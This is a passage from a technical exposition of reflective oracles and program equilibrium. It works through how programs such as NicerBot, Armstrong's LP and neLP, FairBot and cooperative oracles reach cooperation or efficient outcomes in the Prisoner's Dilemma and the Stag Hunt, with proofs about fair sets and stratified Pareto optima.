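The guarantee becomes much weaker if agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, in this setting, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that any departure from its policy would be a disaster, so it never departs and never finds out that it is wrong. The reader raised a similar objection to the 2015 definition, under which suitable beliefs about untried actions could also support almost any outcome.

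In the same setting, even an agent that updates only on its perceptions can learn to cooperate with its copy if it assigns a high enough prior to the hypothesis that its surroundings imitate whatever it does. This hypothesis is false, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's, but it predicts every round correctly. The team considers a high prior on this hypothesis harder to justify than a high prior on the two agents being identical.

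### The reflective universal inductor

In the worked example, the grain of truth is easy to establish because the agents end up with policies that are on their list. This is harder for a prior over all computable universes. An ideal agent's calculations with such a prior are not computable, so a universe that contains the agent is missing from the agent's own list. The team's first solution adds universes whose programs can consult a reflective oracle, as Leike and Wyeth and their colleagues had done for agents that do not predict themselves as part of the world. Their second solution uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor.

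The inductor is the predictor ρ itself, in this case a weighted average over programs that can ask questions about ρ. Each question gives a history h, a bit b and a threshold p, and asks whether ρ gives b a probability greater than p of coming next after h. The replies must meet the same two conditions as a reflective oracle's. The team prove that such an inductor exists for every prior of the kind they allow. It differs from a reflective oracle in several ways:

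| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What programs can ask about | any oracle machine | only the predictor ρ |
| Probability that a program runs forever | the oracle divides it between the results 0 and 1 | ρ leaves it out |
| Agents' priors | can differ | must be the same |
| Number of questions | unlimited | limited for each bit of output |
| Planning | can cover an infinite future | covers a finite number of steps, which can increase over time |

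The team regard the oracle's treatment of programs that run forever as a drawback, because it adds arbitrary amounts, unrelated to simplicity, to the agent's predictions. Agents with the same prior can therefore make different predictions if they use different reflective oracles. With either device, separate replies are independent, so one agent's choice can be evidence about another's only through the agents' beliefs.

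*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open whether the inductor is unique for a given prior. The existence theorem is enough to show that for some priors it is not. Let M be a program that queries whether ρ gives the first bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then prints the answer over and over. Let the prior give M a weight of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all the other programs.

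1. Swap M's weight with that of a program that prints only 1s. By the theorem, an inductor exists for the new prior. It gives the first bit a probability of at least 0.9 of being 1, so M gets the reply 1 and prints only 1s too.
2. M and the other program now behave identically, so swapping their weights back leaves ρ unchanged. The inductor therefore also works for the original prior.
3. Repeating the argument with a program that prints only 0s gives a second inductor for the original prior. Under this one, the first bit has a probability of at most 0.1 of being 1.

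M is like the machine that queries the oracle about itself and returns the answer, because either answer is correct once given. The argument relies on M having most of the weight, so it does not settle whether the inductor for the Solomonoff prior is unique.

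## Can programs cooperate by asking the oracle about each other?

Programs with a reflective oracle can cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they act on the oracle's answers about the other player instead of choosing best responses. Unlike evidential agents, they don't need special beliefs about how their choices are linked. But for the simplest such program, mutual cooperation is only one of many consistent outcomes. Unless they compare source code, programs that cooperate with their copies under every oracle have to risk at least a small loss against a defector.

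### The matching program

Let p and q again be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 cooperate, so that their expected payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q. The matching program cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. If player 1 uses it, the program has to return 1 with probability q. It can do this with a coin and the oracle:

1. Flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and let n be the number of flips.
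2. Find the n-th binary digit of q by binary search, which takes n queries about player 2's program.
3. Return that digit.

The program flips the coin exactly n times with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it returns 1 with probability q. For example, 0.625 is 0.101 in binary, so the program returns 1 if n is 1 or 3, which has probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. A tie at a threshold doesn't matter, because either reply gives a correct binary expansion of q (here 0.101000… or 0.100111…).

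If both players use this program, the only requirement is that p = q. Take any number x from 0 to 1, and let the oracle reply 1 to queries about either program at thresholds below x and 0 at thresholds above x. Both programs then cooperate with probability x, so these replies are correct, and part (ii) of the existence theorem supplies the oracle's replies to all other queries. In *Cooperative Oracles Introduction*, Scott Garrabrant describes the result as a continuum of fixed points. Each player's expected payoff is x, which can be anything from 0 for mutual defection to 1 for mutual cooperation. Best-response agents defect in this game under every reflective oracle, but the choice of oracle determines how likely matching programs are to cooperate. Filan (2026) remarks in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that copying the opponent works "depending on the reflective oracle".

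A matching program does not maximise causal expected utility, because it would gain by defecting if the other player's behaviour stayed fixed. But it gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. An opponent who cooperates with a fixed probability q gets 2q − q = q, so its best choice is always to cooperate. A best-response agent ignores this reason, just as it does against an opponent that tries to predict it. So it defects, the matching program also defects, and both get 0.

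Cooperation between matching programs is also fragile. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 cooperates slightly less often, with probability max(p − e, 0) for some small positive e. Player 1 matches player 2's probability, so p = max(p − e, 0). A positive p would have to equal p − e, which is impossible, so the only solution is p = 0. Both players therefore always defect, however small e is.

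### A small bias towards cooperation

A small change in the other direction leaves only mutual cooperation. Jessica Taylor suggested a program called NicerBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise matches its opponent. It therefore cooperates with probability

p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

Two copies must cooperate with the same probability p, which satisfies p = ε + (1 − ε)p. The only solution is p = 1, so they cooperate under every reflective oracle.

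NicerBot also copes with an opponent that cooperates slightly less often than it does. With ε = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the only consistent outcome is p = 0.91 and q = 0.90. The opponent gets 0.92, less than the 1 it would have got by always cooperating. However, the bias lets an unconditional defector exploit NicerBot. In this section, a player is exploited if its expected payoff is below the amount it could have guaranteed itself. Against the defector, NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and gets −ε on average, although it could have guaranteed itself 0 by defecting.

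In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Garrabrant objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. The version he describes differs slightly from Taylor's, adding ε to the opponent's probability of cooperating, up to a maximum of 1. An opponent can therefore cooperate with probability 1 − ε and get a payoff of 1 + ε, because NicerBot still cooperates with certainty. Taylor's version does not have this problem. Its opponent gets 2p − q = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which is highest at q = 1 if ε < 1/2. Garrabrant's other objections apply to both versions. He sees no obvious way to extend NicerBot to a program that defects against unconditional cooperators, and NicerBot does not look to him like something a general decision theory would produce.

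### Armstrong's programs

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, designed programs that look for changes from which both players would gain. He called the basic version LP, for "locally Pareto". It works as follows:

1. Use the oracle to find its own strategy and the opponent's, to within a small error δ.
2. Check whether both players would gain if each shifted a little probability towards some particular action.
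3. If so, play the strategy found in step 1 with probability 1 − ε, and the action that leads to the improvement with probability ε. Here ε is small but much larger than δ.
4. If not, play the strategy found in step 1.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain from more cooperation whenever p and q are both below 1. Suppose the oracle's replies imply that p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, and let ε be 0.1. LP then cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, not 0.5, so the replies about LP were false. The same happens whenever both players could do better. The only consistent outcomes are therefore the efficient ones, apart from a small error, where at least one player cooperates for certain. This holds under every reflective oracle and against every opponent.

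Efficiency alone does not protect LP. Against an unconditional defector, q = 0, so LP has to cooperate with certainty and gets −1 while the defector gets 2. If the opponent always cooperates, every value of p is efficient, so the oracle can make LP cooperate with any probability. When two copies of LP play each other, one can always cooperate while the other always defects.

Armstrong's non-exploitable version of LP, neLP, first computes the payoff it can guarantee itself, which is 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If its expected payoff is below this by more than the error could explain, it plays the strategy that guarantees this payoff. Otherwise it behaves like LP.

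Suppose the opponent always defects, and count a payoff as clearly below 0 if it is less than −δ, where δ is 0.001. If the program cooperates with probability p, its expected payoff is −p. If p were above 0.001, the program would defect for certain, so p would be 0. If p were below 0.001, the program would find a joint improvement and raise p. So p must be exactly 0.001, where the oracle may answer the question about the payoff at random. The program defects outright about 99% of the time and otherwise cooperates with probability about 0.1.

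Two copies of neLP cannot settle on mutual defection. Both payoffs would be 0, which is not clearly below 0, so both programs would shift towards cooperation. In every consistent outcome, one player cooperates for certain and the other cooperates with probability at least about 1/2. The payoff pairs range from about (0, 1.5) through (1, 1) to about (1.5, 0). Armstrong also considered programs that require more than the guaranteed payoff. These do better against some opponents, but two copies that require too much end up defecting.

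In the Stag Hunt, both LP and neLP can stay at hare, because they test only small shifts, and a small shift toward stag lowers the payoff. If each player hunts stag with probability s, each has an expected payoff of 3(1 − s) + 4s². This is 3 at s = 0 but only 2.74 at s = 0.1, because a player who tries stag usually hunts it alone. The safeguard does not help either, since 3 is the most a hunter can guarantee.

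The expected payoff falls until s = 3/8 and then rises. LP can get stuck at s = 3/8, where a tiny shift in s doesn't change the payoff to first order and each hunter expects only about 2.44. The safeguard in neLP rules this out, because both hunters would switch to hare.

Armstrong pointed out that one could change the program to move towards stag even at a loss while s is below 3/8. Two copies would then both hunt stag. To reach the stag equilibrium with LP as a partner, the program might have to hunt stag with probability up to 3/4 on its own. But if it hunts stag with probability 3/4 and its partner always hunts hare, it gets 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 on average, instead of the 3 it would get by always hunting hare.

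### Fair sets

Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, found a general way to describe programs that respond to each other's behaviour. Let an outcome r be a list of strategies, one for each player, and let rᵢ be player i's strategy in it. Player i has a Kakutani map fᵢ, which gives the set of strategies that the player is willing to use in response to each outcome. The player's fair set Fᵢ contains the outcomes that the player's own response leaves unchanged:

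Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ is in fᵢ(r)}.

In Garrabrant's usage, a player considers an outcome "fair" if the player does not feel exploited in it, though the player may be happy to exploit others.

Best-response agents are a special case. If fᵢ(r) contains player i's best responses to the other strategies in r, then the fair set Fᵢ contains the outcomes in which player i cannot gain by changing strategy. The outcomes in every player's fair set are the Nash equilibria. For the matching program, f₁(p, q) contains only q, so F₁ contains the outcomes where p = q.

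There is always at least one outcome that belongs to every player's fair set. The proof combines the players' maps into one:

1. Let f(r) be the set of outcomes that we get by choosing one strategy from each of f₁(r), …, fₙ(r).
2. Each of these sets is non-empty and convex, so f(r) is too. The graph of f is closed because the graphs of the separate maps are.
3. The set of all outcomes is compact and convex, so by Kakutani's theorem some outcome r is in f(r).
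4. For that outcome, rᵢ is in fᵢ(r) for every player i, so r belongs to every fair set.

The conditions on fᵢ prevent players from making incompatible demands. Suppose player 1 accepted only outcomes with p ≤ q − 0.1, and player 2 only those with q ≤ p − 0.1. No outcome would satisfy both, but neither demand defines a fair set. If q is below 0.1, player 1 has no acceptable response, so f₁ would have to be empty there, and the same is true of f₂ when p is below 0.1.

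In Garrabrant's first example, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma objects only if the other gets more. Player 1's payoff is at least as high as player 2's when 2q − p ≥ 2p − q, which simplifies to p ≤ q. The two fair sets are therefore

F₁: p ≤ q and F₂: q ≤ p.

Both players can use the response min(p, q). It equals p exactly when p ≤ q, and q exactly when q ≤ p, so it produces the right fair sets. It is also continuous, so it is a Kakutani map. The outcomes in both fair sets are those with p = q, as for two matching programs. Each player's payoff there is p, so both prefer p = q = 1.

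In the second example, both players are greedier. Each thinks that they should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Player 1 would then get 1.1 and player 2 would get 0.8. To make player 2 want to agree, player 1 insists that for every unit by which player 1's payoff u₁ falls short of 1.1, player 2's payoff u₂ must fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8:

0.8 − u₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − u₁).

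Substituting u₁ = 2q − p and u₂ = 2p − q gives

p ≤ (40q + 23)/70.

Player 2 has the mirror condition, q ≤ (40p + 23)/70. For every q from 0 to 1, (40q + 23)/70 lies between 23/70 and 63/70, so player 1 can respond with the smaller of p and that value. With other numbers, this formula might not always give a probability, and the demand might not define a fair set.

The common outcomes form a kite in the square of possible values of p and q. At the best one, both conditions hold with equality, so p = (40p + 23)/70, which gives p = q = 23/30. Each player then gets 23/30, or about 0.77, and no common outcome gives either player more. Player 1's condition can be written as u₂ ≤ 0.69 + 0.1u₁ and player 2's as u₁ ≤ 0.69 + 0.1u₂. Together they imply u₂ ≤ 0.759 + 0.01u₂, so u₂ is at most 0.759/0.99 = 23/30, and the same holds for u₁. Both players asked for 1.1 but get less than the 1 that full cooperation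 would have given them.

These greedy players can also be exploited. If player 2 always defects, player 1's condition allows p to be as high as 23/70, where player 1 gets about −0.33 and player 2 gets about 0.66. Player 2 could get up to 0.8 by cooperating, so the condition still deters defection, but it doesn't protect player 1 from a loss.

The proof establishes that a common outcome exists, but not which one the players will reach. Choosing an efficient outcome is a separate problem, and so is bargaining between players with different standards of fairness.

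If the programs' strategies vary continuously with the probabilities they ask about, as in both examples, then each common outcome comes from some reflective oracle. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* shows that one cannot simply drop the continuity condition. For example, a program with three moves might ask the oracle a tied query twice, then play move 1 if both replies are 1, move 2 if both are 0, and move 3 if they differ. One oracle makes it always play move 1, and another makes it always play move 2. But no oracle makes it play each of them half the time, because replying 1 with probability 1/2 leads to move 3 half the time. The set of the program's possible responses is therefore not convex, so the responses do not form a Kakutani map.

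### Cooperation without any exploitation

Garrabrant recalled that the work on fair sets began as an attempt to improve on NicerBot, or to prove that nobody could. The goal was a program that cooperates with itself whichever reflective oracle is in use and is never exploited on average, even by ε. None of the programs above achieves this in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Program | Against a copy | Against an unconditional defector |
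|---|---|---|
| Matching program | both cooperate with the same probability, which can be anything | always defects |
| NicerBot | both always cooperate | cooperates with probability ε |
| LP | at least one always cooperates | always cooperates |
| neLP | one always cooperates, the other at least about half the time | cooperates with probability of about δ |

Garrabrant and his colleagues seem not to have published an answer, but a short argument rules out the goal for programs that base their decision only on the probability that their opponent will cooperate with them. To avoid any loss against an unconditional defector, such a program must defect with certainty when this probability is 0. Now suppose two copies of the program play each other, and the oracle's replies imply that both will defect. Each copy then defects, so the replies are correct. By part (ii), some reflective oracle gives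 these replies, so the copies do not cooperate under every oracle.

The argument still works if the program also asks about its own probability of cooperating, as Armstrong's programs do. Both probabilities are 0 in mutual defection, just as they are when the program defects against an unconditional defector. NicerBot and neLP are exceptions only because they allow a small loss.

A program A could also ask the oracle how its opponent would act against programs that always cooperate or always defect. This does not help, because an opponent can defect against A and otherwise act exactly as A would. Such an opponent passes the same tests as a copy of A. To avoid a loss, A must defect against it, so mutual defection between two copies of A is still consistent.

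Programs can cooperate without an oracle by comparing source code. Suppose a program cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It cooperates with a copy of itself and is never exploited. But it defects against a program that differs from it by one extra space, a fragility that programs based on behaviour are meant to avoid.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* avoids the problem by replacing the oracle with a device that shows each player a random prediction of the opponent's move, along with the prediction that the opponent acted on, and so on. The predictions come from the long-run frequencies in an imagined sequence of moves. A randomly chosen player moves first without a prediction, the other player moves after seeing that move, the first player moves again after seeing the reply, and so on.

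Garrabrant's program for this device cooperates if it gets no prediction, and otherwise copies the predicted move. Two copies cooperate forever. Against an unconditional defector, the program cooperates at most once, at the start, which doesn't affect the long-run frequency of cooperation. It is therefore never exploited. The opening move determines the outcome, whereas a reflective oracle could have given any consistent set of replies.

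A commenter doubted that real agents could use this method, since they would have to calculate the predictions themselves. They would also have to prove that the opponent isn't one that cooperates after every finite prediction but defects in the limit. Agents that can prove such things about each other could use the proofs to cooperate directly.

### Cooperation by proof

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022), the players submit programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, tries to prove from the axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

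Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P is provable, each copy can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The axioms prove this implication from the programs' source code, so they also prove P, and both copies cooperate.

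For two matching programs, mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both consistent, and the oracle determines which occurs. For two copies of FairBot, only mutual cooperation is logically possible. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld notes that Löb's theorem applies regardless of which action is better. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will therefore both defect. The designer of such a program selects the outcome by choosing which statement it tries to prove.

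Proof search has practical drawbacks. No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, although FairBot still cooperates with itself if it checks only proofs up to a large enough length. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

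*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents a computable version of NicerBot that needs neither proofs nor an oracle. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two copies play each other, each simulation can start another, but each has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain almost surely stops. With ε = 0.01, the chain takes about 100 steps on average. Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He later proved that it also cooperates with FairBot, so players who choose different methods can still cooperate.

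An oracle still has an advantage when there are more than two players. Cooper and colleagues show that if each program simulates two others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For small ε this is nearly two, so the simulations may multiply forever. A program with a reflective oracle can query the oracle about any number of opponents without running them.

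## Can the oracle be chosen so that outcomes are Pareto-efficient?

A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle picked so that the players in each game get a Pareto-efficient outcome among those their programs allow. In a single game, such an outcome always exists. Defining efficiency so that one oracle can provide it in every game at once is harder, because the oracle also serves programs whose goals are the opposite of the players' goals.

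### Choosing among correct answers

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a series of forum posts by Garrabrant with Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Stiennon, gives each program a utility function, which could be a comment in its source code. Other programs can calculate this utility with the oracle's help. The series proposes choosing a reflective oracle that is roughly Pareto-efficient for these utilities. The programs still follow their code and the oracle still answers truthfully, so efficiency only serves to choose among correct sets of answers.

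For a single game, let F be the set of outcomes that belong to every player's fair set. The second post of *Cooperative Oracles* proves that F contains an efficient outcome:

1. F is compact and non-empty, because its members are the fixed points of a Kakutani map.
2. The players' payoffs are continuous, and a continuous function reaches a maximum on a non-empty compact set. So some outcomes in F give player 1 the highest payoff available there, and these outcomes form a non-empty compact set too.
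3. From these outcomes, keep those that are best for player 2, then those that are best for player 3, and so on.

Any outcome that remains is efficient within F. If another outcome in F were better for someone and worse for nobody, some player would be the first on the list to gain from it. Everyone earlier on the list would get the same from both outcomes, so step 3 would have chosen the better one when it reached this player.

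If two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with the same probability as the other, every outcome with p = q is possible, where p and q are their probabilities of cooperating. Each player's payoff is then p, so mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome in F.

### The jailer

Suppose the game also has a jailer, who has no actions and wants the prisoners to get as little as possible, with utility u₃ = −u₁ − u₂. If both prisoners cooperate with probability x, they get x each and the jailer gets −2x. Raising x hurts the jailer and lowering it hurts the prisoners, so every x from 0 to 1 is now efficient.

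This problem arises in every game, because for each program with a utility function there is another program with the opposite one. Switching to an oracle that is better for the first program makes the second worse off. So if every program's utility counts, every reflective oracle is Pareto-efficient, and we can't use Pareto-efficiency to choose among them.

The jailer seems irrelevant because the prisoners' programs never refer to the jailer. The third post of *Cooperative Oracles* uses dependence between players to decide whose interests count. Each player i has a set Dᵢ of players it depends on. Its utility uᵢ and its judgement of whether an outcome is fair may depend only on the actions of players in Dᵢ. The relation i ≺ j means that player j depends on player i, directly or through a chain of other players, and i ≺ i holds for every player. The prisoners depend on each other and the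 jailer depends on both, but neither prisoner depends on the jailer.

An outcome r′ is a stratified Pareto improvement on r for player i if it meets three conditions:

- Player i gains: uᵢ(r′) > uᵢ(r).
- Nobody that player i depends on loses: uⱼ(r′) ≥ uⱼ(r) whenever j ≺ i.
- Only players who depend on player i change their strategies: r′ₖ = rₖ unless i ≺ k.

An outcome in F is a stratified optimum for player i if no other outcome in F is a stratified improvement on it for player i. It is a stratified optimum overall if this is true for every player.

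If the prisoners cooperate with some probability x below 1, raising x to 1 is a stratified improvement for prisoner 1, because both prisoners gain. The jailer loses, but the second condition allows this because prisoner 1 does not depend on the jailer. At x = 1, neither prisoner can get more within F. The jailer cannot gain either, because the prisoners do not depend on the jailer and the third condition therefore holds their strategies fixed. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only stratified optimum.

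The third condition also keeps games separate. Without it, an oracle could count as an improvement for two hunters even if it made two drivers in an unrelated game of Chicken worse off.

### Is it only an ordinary Pareto improvement?

After Garrabrant stopped working on the series, the forum author Diffractor continued it. A commenter on Diffractor's version of the definition claimed that every stratified improvement is an ordinary Pareto improvement. On this reading, nobody loses, because the second condition ensures that some players are not made worse off and the third ensures that all the others are unaffected.

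But neither the second nor the third condition protects players who depend on player i when player i does not depend on them. When prisoner 1 gains, the second condition does not protect the jailer because prisoner 1 does not depend on the jailer, and the third does not because the jailer depends on prisoner 1. So moving the prisoners from defection to cooperation is a stratified improvement for each prisoner, but not an ordinary Pareto improvement for all three players.

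Diffractor's post may have added to the confusion by printing the ordering backwards, with i ≺ j meaning that i depends on j. The post's three conditions make sense only with Garrabrant's ordering. Under the printed one, the prisoners could gain only if the jailer did not lose, while the jailer could gain at the prisoners' expense, so the only stratified optimum would be mutual defection.

### Why a stratified optimum exists

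With finitely many players, one can build a stratified optimum group by group, where a group is a set of players who all depend on each other. The two prisoners form one group, and the jailer forms another alone.

1. Start with a group that depends on nobody outside it. From the outcomes that its members consider fair, choose one that is efficient for them, as in the proof for a single game.
2. Fix the strategies of that group. The other players' response maps are still Kakutani maps when these strategies are constants, so the other players still have at least one outcome that they all consider fair.
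3. Repeat with a group that depends only on itself and on groups whose strategies are already fixed, until no players are left.

Suppose the result had a stratified improvement for player i. The earlier groups that player i depends on do not depend on player i, so by the third condition their strategies stay the same. Within player i's own group, player i would gain and nobody would lose. But we already chose an efficient outcome for that group in step 1 or its repetition, so no such improvement exists.

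In the example, the prisoners form the first group, so the procedure fixes mutual cooperation before it reaches the jailer, who has nothing left to decide.

### A chain with no beginning

Because an oracle has to serve infinitely many programs, a stratified optimum may not exist. Garrabrant's example has one player for every integer, so there is no first player. Player i returns 1 with probability rᵢ and gets a payoff of rᵢ. If the previous player's probability rᵢ₋₁ is positive, rᵢ must be half of it. If rᵢ₋₁ is 0, rᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1.

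These responses form a Kakutani map. As rᵢ₋₁ falls to 0, the response rᵢ₋₁/2 also tends to 0, which belongs to the interval allowed at rᵢ₋₁ = 0. (The original post gave a single response there instead of the whole interval, and a reader pointed out that this response was not continuous.)

If a player returns 1 with positive probability, the players before it cannot all do so too, because their probabilities would double at each step back along the chain and eventually exceed 1. So either every player returns 1 with probability 0, or some player is the first with a positive probability and each later player has half the probability of the one before.

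No outcome of either kind is a stratified optimum for everyone. Suppose player 5 is the first with a positive probability. Player 4 gets 0, but would get 1 if r₄ rose to 1. Players 5, 6 and so on would then have to switch to 1/2, 1/4 and so on. This might make player 5 worse off, but player 4 does not depend on player 5. The players before player 4 are unaffected. The change is therefore a stratified improvement for player 4, and the same argument then applies to player 3. If everyone gets 0, any player can improve in the same way.

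A chain with a first player would not cause this problem. That player would return 1 with certainty, and the others would get 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

### Almost stratified optima

Garrabrant therefore weakens the requirement. An outcome is an almost stratified optimum for a player if it is a stratified optimum for that player or a limit of such optima. It is an almost stratified optimum overall if this holds for every player.

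In the chain, the outcome where everyone gets 0 qualifies. For any player i, let player i − 1 be the first with a positive probability, some small ε. Player i can then do no better than accept ε/2, because player i − 1 does not depend on player i. This outcome is a stratified optimum for player i, and it tends to the outcome where everyone gets 0 as ε goes to 0.

The outcome in which every probability is 0 is also the only almost stratified optimum. In every stratified optimum for player i, rᵢ is positive, because player i could otherwise raise it to 1. Player i + 1 therefore returns 1 with probability exactly rᵢ/2, and this equation still holds in the limit. An outcome that is almost optimal for every player must satisfy the equation for every i, which is possible only if every probability is 0, so the weaker notion selects the outcome that every player likes least.

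Garrabrant still considers the notion natural. The players have only roughly continuous access to what the others do, because their responses form Kakutani maps and their utilities are continuous. He thinks an outcome should fail the test only if one can point out an improvement in a continuous way.

To weaken the condition, Garrabrant takes the closure of each player's set of stratified optima, and then looks for an outcome that belongs to all the closures. In the chain, these closures are nonempty because each player has stratified optima, although no outcome is a stratified optimum for all of them. The commenter who saw only ordinary Pareto improvements also thought that the weakening could not help, because the closure of an empty set is empty. This would be correct if one first looked for the outcomes that are optimal for everyone and then took the closure.

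The proof that an almost stratified optimum always exists uses compactness:

1. For any finite list of players, some outcome in F is a stratified optimum for everyone on the list. The argument is the same as in the finite case, with the groups on the list taken in order of dependency. For players 3 and 8 in the chain, for example, it is enough for player 2 to have a positive probability.
2. The almost stratified optima for each player form a closed set. By step 1, any finite number of these sets have an outcome in common.
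3. F is compact even when there are infinitely many players. In a compact set, if every finite selection from a family of closed subsets has a common member, then the whole family does. So some outcome is an almost stratified optimum for every player.

### Diffractor's two theorems

Diffractor extended these results from outcomes of games (lists of strategies) to oracles. Each player is a pair of oracle machines, one that chooses the player's action and one that calculates the player's utility. The utility machine must stop with probability 1 under every oracle and return 0 or 1, and the player's utility is the probability that it returns 1. The stopping requirement makes the utility continuous in the oracle's reply probabilities, which the compactness argument needs.

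A player depends on itself and on every player that either of its machines may ask the oracle about. The first two conditions for a stratified improvement are the same as before, except that they compare two reflective oracles instead of two outcomes. The third requires that players who do not depend on player i get the same utility under both oracles.

Theorem 1 also uses the term "well-founded" for groups that avoid the problem of the endless chain. A group of players who depend on each other is well-founded if it is finite and its members ask only about each other and about members of other well-founded groups. The simplest case is a finite group whose members ask about nobody outside it.

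**Theorem 1.** There is a reflective oracle that is an almost stratified optimum for all players and a stratified optimum for every player in a well-founded group.

Diffractor calls this a strong cooperative oracle. A weak cooperative oracle has only the first property. Most games in game theory have finitely many players whose payoffs depend only on each other, so strong cooperative oracles are enough for them.

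Theorem 2 establishes which outcomes an oracle can produce. It applies to a game whose players meet the following conditions:

- there are finitely many of them, each with finitely many possible actions;
- they can ask the oracle about each other and about no other players;
- they stop with probability 1 when they ask about each other;
- their strategies vary continuously with the probabilities of everyone's actions.

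**Theorem 2.** For every outcome that belongs to all the players' fair sets, some reflective oracle makes the players play it.

As a corollary, every efficient outcome in F results from some strong cooperative oracle.

Diffractor sketched a proof of the weak form of Theorem 1, similar to the compactness argument, but omitted the full proofs because they were too long, and offered to post them if readers were interested. For players with two actions, the reason Theorem 2 should hold is simple. Suppose the oracle answers queries about each player as if that player took action 1 with the probability given by a chosen outcome in F. Each player's strategy depends only on these probabilities, so every player does what the oracle's replies imply, and the replies are correct. The players ask about nobody else, so part (ii) of the existence theorem can supply the remaining replies without changing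 what the players do.

### What the players do under a cooperative oracle

In the Stag Hunt, a best-response agent hunts stag if the other hunter does so with probability above 3/4. In its simplest form, each hunter can therefore ask the oracle directly about the other:

A₁ = O(A₂, 3/4) and A₂ = O(A₁, 3/4).

The consistent outcomes are the usual three equilibria.

Every strong cooperative oracle makes these hunters hunt stag. To see why, take any reflective oracle that leads to one of the other equilibria, and change it as follows:

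1. Set the replies to the two hunters' questions to 1, and make the other replies about the hunters correct too.
2. Keep the old replies about all programs that do not depend on the hunters. These replies are still correct, because nothing those programs ask about has changed.
3. Use part (ii) of the existence theorem to supply correct replies about the remaining programs.

The new oracle is reflective, and it raises both hunters' payoffs from 3 to 4 without affecting anyone who does not depend on them. The old oracle was therefore not a stratified optimum for the hunters. The hunters do not have to compare the stag and hare equilibria themselves, because the choice of oracle already determines which one they play.

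In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative oracle does not improve the outcome for the best-response agents of Fallenstein and colleagues. Their only equilibrium is mutual defection, so F has a single member, which is automatically efficient within F.

Two matching programs cooperate. The two greedy players who each wanted 1.1 get 23/30 each, which is the best outcome that both accept.

A cooperative oracle's outcomes are therefore efficient only relative to the programs. Diffractor described this as splitting the formalisation of functional decision theory, for agents with unlimited computing power, into two problems: finding the right program for the agent, and finding an oracle that selects an efficient outcome. Cooperative oracles address only the second problem.

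### Strategies that jump

Theorem 2 requires continuous strategies, which best-response agents do not have. In Matching Pennies, the matching player always plays tails if the other player's probability of heads is below 1/2 and heads if it is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, any mixture is a best response. A continuous strategy can approximate this only by shifting very quickly from tails to heads near 1/2.

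This makes little difference in the Stag Hunt. Suppose each hunter's probability of hunting stag rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the other's goes from 0.74 to 0.76. These strategies are continuous and still have three consistent outcomes, in which both hunters hunt stag with probability 0, 0.74/0.98 (about 0.755) or 1. By the corollary, a strong cooperative oracle can lead both hunters to hunt stag. Theorem 2 would add nothing for exact best-response agents in games with fixed rational payoffs, because the earlier construction already gives an oracle for every Nash equilibrium.

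In January 2018, Diffractor concluded that one could not yet drop the continuity condition. When publishing the theorems in September, Diffractor was still unsure whether the condition was necessary. The difficulty is that the fair-set framework allows a player to have a whole convex set of acceptable responses, and it is unclear what this means for an actual program. It could mean that the program responds to ties at random, so that different oracles produce different responses. But these responses need not form a convex set, as the earlier example of a program that makes a tied query twice shows.

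Diffractor's example is a program with three moves that plays against a fair coin F. It asks the oracle whether F returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may randomize its reply. If the reply is 0, the program plays move 3. If the reply is 1, it asks again and plays move 1 if the second reply is 1, or move 2 if it is 0. If the oracle replies 1 with probability x, the program plays moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x.

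| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle with x = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Oracle with x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway between these responses | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Oracle with x = 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 |

The response halfway between the first two gives move 3 probability 1/4, which requires x = 3/4. But move 1 then has probability 9/16 instead of the required 5/8. So no reflective oracle produces the halfway response, although a Kakutani map that contains the first two responses must also contain it.

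Another interpretation is that the program might never stop, which would let the oracle attribute any mixture of moves to it. Diffractor found this unrealistic, because a player who is indifferent between heads and tails still makes a move.

### Searching for an efficient outcome

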